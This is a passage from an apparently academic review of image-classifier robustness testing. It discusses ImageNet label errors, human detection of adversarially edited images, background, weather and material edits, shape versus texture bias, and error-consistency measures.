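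People can disagree even about whether a label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of photographs. The share of labels found to be wrong was 11.1% in the newer relabelling (excluding photographs the annotators were unsure about) and 15.7% in the older one.

A test can count an edit as harmful even when the classifier's new answer is correct. This can happen when a photograph shows several objects or has the wrong label. If a photograph shows both a computer mouse and a keyboard, a classifier may answer "computer mouse" before a change of lighting and "computer keyboard" after it. Both answers are correct, but the test counts the second as an error. Classifiers also learn some of ImageNet's labelling habits, so they can reproduce its wrong labels and be marked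 correct. Guo's figures imply that roughly 5% of the photographs ResNet-50 classifies "correctly" have a wrong label. If an edit makes the network name the object that is really there, the test wrongly records a successful attack.

Song and colleagues could measure this effect without editing more images, by recalculating the error rates on only the photographs that have a correct label and show only one labelled object. About 59% of the photographs in Guo's count meet both conditions. If the 430 classes Song and colleagues used are typical, more than 12,000 of their 21,500 photographs would qualify.

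### Failures that every model shares

Doubtful labels do the most harm when researchers look for failures that many models share. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet photographs (3.8% of the set) that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those on which the annotators had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were the kind of hard image researchers would want, with a correct label, a single labelled object and no model naming a class that was present.

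The arithmetic is simple:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of all pictures that are wrongly labelled, c is the share of wrongly labelled pictures that pass the filter, f is the share of all pictures that pass, and θ is the share of passing pictures that are wrongly labelled. Guo's figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs fooled all 66 classifiers, compared with about 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of photographs that passed, the share of wrong labels among them rose about 1.4-fold.

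When Guo applied ImageNet-D's selection rule to the ImageNet validation set, 41.4% of the selected photographs had a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues had tested models on ordinary ImageNet photographs that several models had misclassified, so much of the shared difficulty they found was probably shared disagreement with bad labels. The 41.4% figure does not apply to ImageNet-D itself, whose pictures come from a generator and whose labels people checked. Careful checking can work. People also chose the final pictures for ImageNet-A, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

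The same formula applies to edited pictures that no longer contain their original object. Suppose 5% of edited pictures are out-of-class in this way, every model fails on them, and 20% of edited pictures fool all eleven models. Then a quarter of the pictures that fool all eleven are out-of-class (0.05 × 1 / 0.20), so the edited pictures that transfer best are most in need of a human check.

A language model alone probably cannot replace people here. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult photographs for which the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, differed from those of trained annotators. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half of these cases and rejected it in the rest. Neither the annotators nor the model was reliable alone on these photographs, though newer models may do better.

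### Whether people notice the editing

For *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 participants to rate pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each participant saw 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50 pictures altered by one of six attacks, three of which change colours and three of which use diffusion models. Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the study included several attention checks.

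Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack's altered pictures as indistinguishable from real ones only if they had evidence that the average ratings of the two differed by no more than 0.2. They chose this margin based on how much the ratings of real photographs varied between samples of participants. Many studies would instead accept the lack of a significant difference as enough, which is a mistake because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

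None of the six attacks passed. The automatic score in the table combines eight common measures of image quality. For each measure, the best attack gets five points and the worst gets none.

| Attack | Rating of real pictures | Rating of altered pictures | Gap | Automatic score | Altered pictures that GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 17 | 29% |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 11 | 61% |
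| SemanticAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 21 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 21 | 89% |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 19 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 31 | 95% |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Natural Color Fool got by far the best automatic score, although people found it the most obvious. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps, got the lowest scores. GPT-4o agreed with people on the obvious attacks but missed most of the AdvPP pictures and many of the ACA ones, so it is most useful for catching edits that people would notice anyway.

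These results show whether people noticed the editing. They don't show whether the edits made the label wrong, because participants never had to name the object. A lizard with unnatural red patches looks edited but is still a lizard. Fazlija and colleagues also attacked only one classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel noise, and that training may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than usual.

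*SCOOTER* did not test the edit search of Song and colleagues, so it is unknown how natural the search's pictures look to people. Song and colleagues relied on their language model and on automatic scores. Two of those scores, DINOv2 similarity and the Fréchet Inception Distance, are of the kind that was misleading in *SCOOTER*. The Fréchet distance measures how much a set of altered pictures differs statistically from the originals, so lower is better. With Swin as the source model, Natural Color Fool did better than the edit search on both similarity (0.96 against 0.78) and distance (41.5 against 60.6).

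Song and colleagues also used five image-quality measures that don't require the original picture. The edit search beat Natural Color Fool on all five, and on three of the measures it ranked in the top three of nine attacks. These results are more encouraging, but the measures only estimate how good a picture looks, and a picture can look good even if the rocking chair in it is unrecognisable.

### Whether the scene could occur

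Gemma checks whether the edited picture is a plausible result of the instruction, not whether the instruction describes a plausible scene. The prompt limits the language model to ordinary edit requests, so most single edits probably describe plausible scenes, but combined edits may not. Snow, beaches and wicker chairs are all common, but a wicker rocking chair on a snowy beach at dusk is rare.

A rare scene can still be a fair test of what a classifier relies on if people can name the object immediately. Rarity matters for predicting how often the classifier will make errors in use. If an edit raises the error rate by 20 percentage points, but such scenes make up only one in a thousand pictures the classifier receives, the overall error rate rises by 0.02 points. None of the tests here includes an estimate of how often its scenes occur.

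### Whether failure carries over to real photographs

Dünkel and colleagues compared generated weather with real weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on the collection's weather photographs and on generated pictures of the same objects. Its accuracy on the real photographs was 68.4% overall, with 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog, though only 24 photographs showed fog. On the generated pictures, its accuracy stayed around 95% up to a moderate strength of weather and then fell, most of all in fog, but remained above its accuracy on real weather.

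Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs were harder partly for reasons other than weather, such as poor image quality and partially hidden objects. This is plausible, since some of the example photographs have these problems. The comparison therefore cannot confirm that generated snow affects a classifier as real snow does. Here, a test on generated images would have made the classifier look too reliable, the opposite of the worry about Song and colleagues' edits.

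Wei and colleagues tested whether easily generated synthetic changes predict classifiers' failures on pictures from a real camera. They used existing sets of recaptured images, which researchers had made by displaying ImageNet photographs on a screen or printing them, then photographing the result under many conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues took the photographs that the model originally got right, applied nine synthetic corruptions at two strengths, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They treated the photographs with the lowest averages as the riskiest.

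The next table shows the percentage of real failures found by testing only the riskiest 20% of the photographs. Testing a random 20% would find about 20% of the failures.

| How the photographs are ranked | Failures found, mild screen recaptures | Failures found, mild print recaptures |
|---|---|---|
| Response to synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Response to "natural" transformations | 60% | 37% |
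| Confidence on the original photograph | 58% | 36% |

For example, if 60 of 400 photographs would fail on screen recapture, testing the riskiest 80 would find about 40 of those 60. The "natural" transformations in the second row are only small changes in geometry and brightness, so the table gives no reason to prefer synthetic corruptions to edits of weather, background or material.

The ranking depended on the individual photograph. When Wei and colleagues gave each photograph the score of another photograph of the same class, the ranking did little better than chance. Some photographs are evidently fragile, as the edit search also suggested. The model's confidence on the original identifies many of them.

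"Mild" covers every condition in which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy, so some of these recaptures were still hard for the models. On the hardest print recaptures, where average accuracy was below 20%, the ranking was close to random. Wei and colleagues had not completed a human review of the recapture labels, so some failures may come from pictures in which nobody could recognise the object.

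Recapturing a printed or displayed image shows the effects of a real lens, sensor, screen, printer and light source, but it does not change the scene. A dog photographed on a lawn is still on the same lawn in the same weather, with the same fur. If synthetic tests predict classifiers' failures on recaptured images, that therefore supports using such tests for image quality, but it offers little support for edits that move the dog to a snowfield.

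The same method could test those edits if researchers had photographs of the same object in different conditions. A fixed outdoor camera records the same parked cars and benches in sunshine, fog and snow. Researchers could edit the sunny pictures to add snow, rank them by the classifier's response, and count how many of the failures in real snow fall among the riskiest 20%. The edits would be useful only if this ranking caught more of those failures than a ranking by the classifier's confidence on the original sunny pictures.

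## What background, weather and material changes do to a classifier

An edit can lead a classifier to a wrong label by removing information about the object, as fog does when it hides half of a boat, or by adding information that points to another label, as a lawn under the boat might. Each of the three transformation types that Song and colleagues use can do both.

| Transformation type | What it can remove | What it can add |
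|---|---|---|
| Background | The object's usual setting | The usual setting of another class |
| Weather | Contrast, and whatever lies behind the snow, rain or fog | A snowy or wet landscape |
| Material and colour | The object's usual surface | The surface of something else |

### How a background becomes evidence

Training adjusts a classifier until its labels are mostly right, whichever part of the picture those labels depend on. If fish usually appear in water, water becomes evidence for fish. Suppose a training set has equally many photographs of fish and birds, and water appears in 60% of the fish photographs but only 10% of the bird photographs. Water in a new picture then multiplies the odds of "fish" against "bird" by six. If the bird is in clear view and its appearance favours "bird" by 100 to 1, the water hardly matters. If the bird is small and blurred and favours "bird" by only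 3 to 1, the water tips the balance to "fish" by 2 to 1. (This assumes that birds look much the same with and without water behind them.)

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used the ImageNet-9 test to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. They then used software to cut out each object and paste it onto the background of another photograph, making one set with backgrounds from the same class and another with backgrounds from a random class. Both sets contain the same objects and the same kind of pasting marks, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them mostly reflects how much it uses the background to identify the class.

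| Network and training data | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3s, ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0, ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, the nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the difference between their gaps must come from training. Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the number of classes, but neither explained much of the difference.

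Without the same-class pictures, the test would have greatly exaggerated the effect of a misleading background. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 19.9 points between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, but it lost 13.9 points even when the new background came from the right class. Changing the background's class therefore accounted for only 6 points, less than half the loss from cutting and pasting or from removing the particular scene around the object.

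Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. As with the edit search, this figure is high partly because each object had many chances to fail. Their results for single backgrounds are better evidence of a reusable weakness. One background from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, although few other insect backgrounds came close. This network was trained only on the nine classes, which seems to increase dependence on backgrounds.

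They also estimate that such a classifier needs the background to label about 35% of the images correctly, because it labels the original correctly but fails when the object is pasted onto a random background. This estimate is probably too high, since the cutting and pasting must cause some of those failures.

### Degrees of mismatch

A random background can be anything from nearly right for an object to absurd, so Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how closely the two matched in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects from up to 918 classes. They measured how related two classes are by how similar the weights for each class are in the final layer of ten trained classifiers.

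Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less related, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs than for the most related. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible seams. This is good evidence that many kinds of model share a dependence on background.

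The result depends on how relatedness is measured. When Bersch and colleagues used distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, or from CLIP's text model, accuracy followed quite different curves. The type of background also mattered. Nature scenes mostly lowered accuracy more when they were less related to the object, while some scenes of human surroundings lowered it less. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike, so classifiers associate them more strongly with particular objects, but they did not test this.

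In one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, Bersch and colleagues also examined which label each small patch of the picture supported before the network combined the patches into an answer. In some of the errors, many patches already supported the correct label, which was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the network's first answer with its second, partly based on how tightly the patches supporting each one cluster together. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the same pictures they had used to choose it. However, in most of the extra errors on badly matched backgrounds, no patch showed much sign of the object.

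### Backgrounds and vision-language models

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. A version of CLIP lost 23.8 points on average compared with the original photographs. Three classes lost almost nothing, while three lost more than 50 points. The originals were unedited, so these losses include any damage from the editor, which may be worse for some kinds of object than for others.

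Agarwal and colleagues also examined CLIP's errors on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with an easy group and a hard group, which is meant to show animals in unusual settings. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard one. To find the cause of each error, they hid groups of patches from the model and measured how much its support for the wrong label fell. The background was the main cause of only 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Animals in unusual places may also stand in different poses or further from the camera, so lower accuracy on one set of real photographs than on another does not show that the background caused the difference.

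*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, in which the same bird appears at the same size and position on different backgrounds. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. As a control, the test also moved birds to a new background of the same type. For two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, changing the type of background moved the score margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as changing the scene within a type. The type of background therefore matters, but a new scene of the same type still moves the margin more than half as much.

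Whether a background helps depends on the chat model. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) found that removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), removing the background helped when the object was clear, and blurring it worked best overall. The paper's proposed explanation is that a blurred background still gives some context without distracting the model.

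### What weather does to a picture

Fog mixes the light from an object with light from the fog itself. If t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, then

seen brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness

Suppose a boat's hull has a brightness of 0.8 and the water next to it 0.3. With t = 0.2, the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The edge of the hull stays in the same place but becomes much fainter, and it fades further as the boat moves away.

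Falling snow completely hides small parts of the object and leaves the rest fairly clear. Snow on the ground changes the object's background but may not hide any of the object. The instruction "make it snow" can produce both changes.

Weather and background overlap in CounterAnimals, which counts snow as a type of background. *SwordBench* (2026), which regroups the CounterAnimals photographs for another purpose, lists snow as the common setting for polar bears and ptarmigans, and greenery for prairie chickens. Adding snowy ground to a photograph would therefore put a prairie chicken in an unusual setting, but might make a ptarmigan easier to recognise.

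### Classifiers under gradually stronger changes

The largest test of generated weather is CNS-Bench, in which Dünkel and colleagues evaluated more than 40 classifiers on 14 changes at five severities. Six of the changes are weather or similar conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), and the other eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy. Dünkel and colleagues trained a small add-on to an image generator for every combination of change and class. Increasing the add-on's strength makes the snow heavier, for instance, while the picture's layout stays roughly the same. After filtering, the benchmark has about 32,000 pictures at each severity and as many without any change.

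The table shows accuracy averaged over all 14 changes. Its last column gives the rise in error relative to AlexNet's, so AlexNet would score 1.00.

| Classifier | No change | Severity 1.5 | Severity 2.5 | Rise in error relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 85% | 72% | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary training | 87% | 82% | 69% | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 79% | 0.69 |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 88% | 79% | 0.61 |
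| VMamba | 91% | 89% | 80% | 0.57 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 87% | 81% | 0.23 |

Mild changes did little harm, but strong ones lowered accuracy for every classifier. CLIP was six points behind ConvNeXt-B on unchanged pictures but two points ahead at the highest severity, so the classifiers' ranking depends on how strong the change is, even in these averages.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded a failure point for each picture, which is the smallest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong:

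s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c}

Here X(S) is the picture at severity S, f is the classifier and c is the correct class. In practice, the failure point is the lowest tested severity at which the classifier makes an error. If it classifies a fox correctly at severities 0.5 and 1.0 but incorrectly at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, even if it is correct again at 2.0.

Failure points show differences that don't appear in an average. The next table shows how many errors two imaginary classifiers make on the same 100 pictures.

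| Severity | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

A and B both average 30 errors, but B would be the better choice where snow is only light, and A where it is usually at severity 1.5.

Dünkel and colleagues found that failures accumulated gradually as snow grew heavier, but with the cartoon style, many pictures failed together at about severity 1.5. This may be because classifiers started to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and a fairly reasonable answer for a cartoon. If so, the cartoon style adds evidence for another label, whereas snow mostly removes information.

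The ranking of classifiers depended on both the type and the severity of the change. With the painting style, the ordinary ViT did better than the other designs at low severity and worse at high severity. With the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every severity. Dünkel and colleagues treated two classifiers as tied when the uncertainty ranges of their accuracies overlapped, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversals.

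If all classifiers had the same profile of weaknesses and differed only in overall severity, the same classifiers should do best on every change. The reversals in ranking are therefore evidence against a single shared profile, but classifiers could still share narrower weaknesses, such as doing badly in thick fog.

CNS-Bench cannot separate the effect of hiding the object from the effect of changing the background either. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may make changes beyond the one requested, so a picture of "heavy snow" may combine a partly hidden object with an unfamiliar landscape. A cleaner test would put falling snow in front of an object in a familiar scene in one set of pictures and settled snow behind an unobstructed object in another.

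### Shape against texture

A change of material mainly alters an object's surface. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers follow an object's surface or its shape when the two indicate different classes. They used style transfer to copy the surface patterns of one picture onto the shapes of another. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a score of 64%.

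Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks. Among answers that matched one of the two categories, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Answers that matched neither category were common for both people and networks.

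A likely reason is that a network can do much of the ImageNet task without recognising whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a variant of ResNet-50 that uses only 9-by-9-pixel patches and cannot use how they fit together. Its top five answers included the correct label for 70.0% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. The preference for texture is not built into the design, because ResNet-50 followed the shape 81% of the time after training on pictures with the surface patterns of random paintings.

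Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the standard reading of this experiment. They object that the copied "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline, such as parts of a clock face, and that it also fills the background, so the picture contains much more texture than shape. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

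Their more general objection is that a conflict between cues shows which one a network follows when both are present, but doesn't show which one it needs. A network might label a picture "elephant" because of elephant skin, yet still recognise cats well with their fur smoothed away. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of models classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and models kept.

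| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that modern training reduces this dependence. With pictures 224 pixels wide, ResNet-50 performed fairly well on squares about 75 pixels wide but very badly on squares about 37 pixels wide. It evidently needs pieces big enough to show the form of a part, which a network that recognised only fine surface patterns would not need.

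The columns are not equally severe tests. Burgert and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet pictures show that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% must come from this. Comparing people and networks within one column is safer, and there the older claim partly holds. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, and CLIP lost only 5%. ResNet-50 does depend on texture more than people do, although it also uses shape much more than the conflict test suggested.

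*Response Wide Shut?* seems to suggest the opposite for chat models, since reducing pictures to line drawings of their edges hurt the models' performance more than shuffling the pictures did. But a line drawing lacks texture, colour and background together, so this result does not show which loss hurt performance.

### Texture, colour and material

Song and colleagues put materials and colours in one category. Painting a car red changes its colour and little else. A knitted backpack has a different texture from a nylon one, and probably softer edges. Making a rocking chair out of wicker changes its colour and texture, and may also put small gaps in its solid parts, which would alter its local shape.

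The tests above suggest that some of these edits should be more harmful than others. The models in the table lost between 2% and 8% of their accuracy when colour was removed, and Ibrahim and colleagues found only small losses from coloured lighting. An edit that only repaints the object is therefore probably among the mildest, unless the new colour is typical of another class. Painting a lemon green, for example, removes the clue its usual colour gave and may also make it look like a lime. None of these experiments changed an object's material while keeping its colour and shape fixed, so it is unclear how much harm a change of material does by itself.

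The importance of each cue also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the datasets. Smoothing the texture did much more harm on aerial and satellite images than on everyday photographs. These results make sense if networks learn whatever distinguishes the classes in their training data, such as the colour of stained tissue or the pattern of a ploughed field. A list of changes that harm ImageNet classifiers may therefore be of little use for a classifier trained for a different task.

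### Whether the three types are real categories

Some broad differences between types of change hold across models. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a new background reduced performance more than coloured lighting in all eleven of their models, whether they trained only a simple classifier on top of the model or retrained the whole model. The size of the reduction varied widely, however. After full retraining, a new background reduced performance by between 9.8 points, for a vision transformer, and 44.7 points, for a model that had first learned to fill in missing parts of pictures.

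The differences within each type are at least as important. A new background can lower one class's score by more than 50 points and barely affect another's. Snow can obscure the object or form a familiar landscape behind it, and a new "material" can be a coat of paint or a different structure. "Background", "weather" and "material and colour" are useful headings for generating varied edits, but each covers several kinds of change that mislead classifiers for different reasons. Showing that one weather instruction is reusable would therefore be weak evidence that another is.

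It would be more informative to record whether each edit hides part of the object, weakens its edges, removes its usual setting, or adds something typical of another class. Two edits with the same effect should then do similar harm, even if one changes the weather and the other changes the background.

### Whether joined edits do more harm than their parts

In the earlier bird example, two edits that are harmless alone can cause an error together. In clear air and without water, the bird's appearance favours "bird" over "fish" by 100 to 1. Adding fog reduces the odds to 3 to 1, and "bird" still wins. Adding water without fog makes them 100 to 6, and "bird" wins again. With both fog and water, "fish" wins by 6 to 3. This happens even though neither edit changes the other's effect on the odds.

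Burgert and colleagues found something similar when they weakened two cues at once. Networks were most accurate when only shape remained, less accurate when only texture remained, and lost nearly all their accuracy when only colour remained. Losing texture is therefore a minor problem when shape remains to compensate, but a serious one when shape is lost too.

Song and colleagues' instructions did cause more errors on new photographs when the search could join edits, but possible differences in coverage make that comparison inconclusive. A direct test would make four versions of each photograph: unchanged, with the first edit, with the second, and with both. If J is the attack score, then

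J(both) − J(first) − J(second) + J(unchanged)

is zero when the effects of the two edits on the score simply add up, and positive when joining them does extra harm. The search already calculates the first three terms whenever it joins two single edits, so the only additional cost would be one query for each unchanged photograph. The calculation would have to include the joined edits that the search rejected, because the ones it kept are by definition those that raised the score.

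## Whether different models fail on the same images

The transfer tests use edits that had already fooled a classifier. Other researchers have compared the mistakes many classifiers make on ordinary photographs, which were not chosen to cause errors. If classifiers share a weakness to unusual backgrounds or materials, they should misclassify photographs with those features more often than other photographs, and different classifiers should fail on the same ones.

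### Sixteen factors on 50,000 photographs

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to compare every photograph in the ImageNet validation set with three typical pictures of its class. The typical pictures were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotators were given a list of 16 factors, including pose, background, colour and texture. They ticked those that made the photograph different and explained the difference in words.

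Most photographs differ from the typical ones in several ways. Annotators ticked pose for 80% of them and background for 71%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore gave each photograph one main factor, using software to find the ticked factor closest in meaning to the annotator's explanation. They then calculated an error ratio for each factor and model:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with that main factor / error rate on all photographs

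A ratio of 1 means that a model misclassifies photographs in a group about as often as photographs overall. One vision transformer misclassified 16% of all photographs but about a third of those in the texture, occlusion and subcategory groups, where its ratios were between 2.02 and 2.11. Occlusion means that something blocks part of the object, and subcategory means that the object is a distinct type within its class, such as a minivan among cars.

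The main comparison covered 209 models, most of them convolutional networks. The table shows how nine of the factors turned out.

| Main factor | Photographs | Difficulty for most models |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 15,031 | Comparatively easy |
| Background | 14,743 | Comparatively easy |
| Colour | 6,138 | Comparatively easy |
| Pattern | 5,938 | Comparatively easy |
| Shape | 675 | Hard |
| Subcategory | 586 | Hard |
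| Texture | 283 | Hard |
| Another object in the way | 80 | Hard |
| Multiple objects | 41 | Hard |

Models with the same overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor. Models that had learned without labels, models with more training data and models trained with methods meant to improve robustness all had much the same profile of errors. (A later section covers experiments that changed the profile by altering the training pictures.)

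The factors associated with mistakes varied with the kind of object. The vision transformer had trouble with partly hidden snakes, but its mistakes on dogs were mostly associated with unusual breeds and with other objects in the picture. Its mistakes on clothing and household goods came from unusual styles, darkness and texture. A factor that causes difficulty on average may therefore have little effect in a particular class.

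### Why background seems harmless here

In ImageNet-X, photographs that differ mainly in background are among the easier ones to classify, while Song and colleagues found that changes including new backgrounds made classifiers fail on most photographs. Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different things.

ImageNet-X measures ordinary variation. Its validation photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found each factor in similar proportions in the validation set and a sample of 12,000 training photographs. A new background in this collection may be only a slight change, such as a different lawn. Song and colleagues' search keeps only edits that cause errors, so it can find failures even if most new backgrounds cause none.

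The error ratio is also a poor way to detect harm from a factor that most photographs share. Because 71% of photographs have an unusual background, the average error rate already includes most of any harm such backgrounds do. Background is the main factor for 29% of the photographs, so its error ratio could reach 2 only if the ratio for all the others averaged about 0.6. A factor that covers only 283 photographs can have a high ratio with little effect on the average.

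Choosing the one factor that most distinguishes each photograph adds a further bias. When that factor is the background, the object probably looks fairly typical, whereas when it is texture, the object looks unusual, as a sheared sheep does. The low ratio for background may therefore partly reflect how easy those objects are to recognise. Experiments that put the same object on different backgrounds avoid this problem, and they found that changing the background can reduce accuracy.

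The results for surfaces fit the earlier evidence better. Models struggled with unusual texture but handled unusual colour easily, which supports treating changing an object's material and repainting it as different kinds of edit. ImageNet-X provides little evidence about weather because it has no weather factor. Its closest factors are brighter and darker lighting, and most models handled both well.

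### Small groups and wrong labels

Some of the hard factors cover very few photographs, which makes their error ratios uncertain. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of all photographs and 40% of those in one group, giving an error ratio of 2. Allowing for chance in which photographs were included, the plausible range is about 1.7 to 2.3 for the 283 photographs in the texture group and about 1.25 to 2.75 for the 41 in the multiple-objects group. Testing 209 models does not remove this uncertainty, because all of them are tested on the same 41 photographs. If a few of those have wrong labels, every model's ratio rises.

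Bad labels could plausibly explain the shared weaknesses, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest. They compared the original labels with newer ones from other researchers and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where models did worst.

Label errors would collect in some factor groups even if the factors themselves did not cause models to fail. An annotator who compares a tiger mislabelled as a tiger cat with typical pictures of tiger cats will see a different kind of animal and may well tick "subcategory" or "texture". Photographs with several objects also often have doubtful labels.

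A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misclassifies 12% of correctly labelled photographs and 80% of wrongly labelled ones, regardless of the factor involved. If 12% of all labels are wrong, its overall error rate is about 20%. If 30% of the labels in the subcategory group are wrong, its error rate there is about 32%. The error ratio is then 1.6, even though unusual subcategories caused none of the errors.

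Recalculating the ratios on correctly labelled photographs of a single object would show how much of the pattern remains. Until someone does this, the ImageNet-X results are good evidence that models have similar error profiles, but weaker evidence that texture or occlusion causes the errors.

### Measuring whether errors coincide

Similar error rates on a group do not mean that two models fail on the same photographs. Each could misclassify 40% of the photographs with unusual textures, with only a small overlap between them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which applies a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

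kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that two models both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what this share would be if their errors were independent. For models with accuracies p and q, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The table shows kappa for different amounts of overlap between their errors.

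| Both wrong | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Observed agreement looks high even in the second row, where the errors overlap only by chance. This is why the formula subtracts expected agreement.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. If two models are equally accurate, kappa would be 0.5 if one copied half of its answers from the other and produced the rest independently. In the example, the copied answers would include 10 shared errors, and chance would add 2 more among the rest, for the total of 12 in the third row.

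This reading does not hold when the accuracies differ, because a low kappa can then just mean that one model makes many more mistakes. If one model is right on 95% of images and another on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35%. Their kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the weaker model misclassifies every image that the better one does. Kappa also does not measure whether the models choose the same wrong label.

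### Networks compared with people

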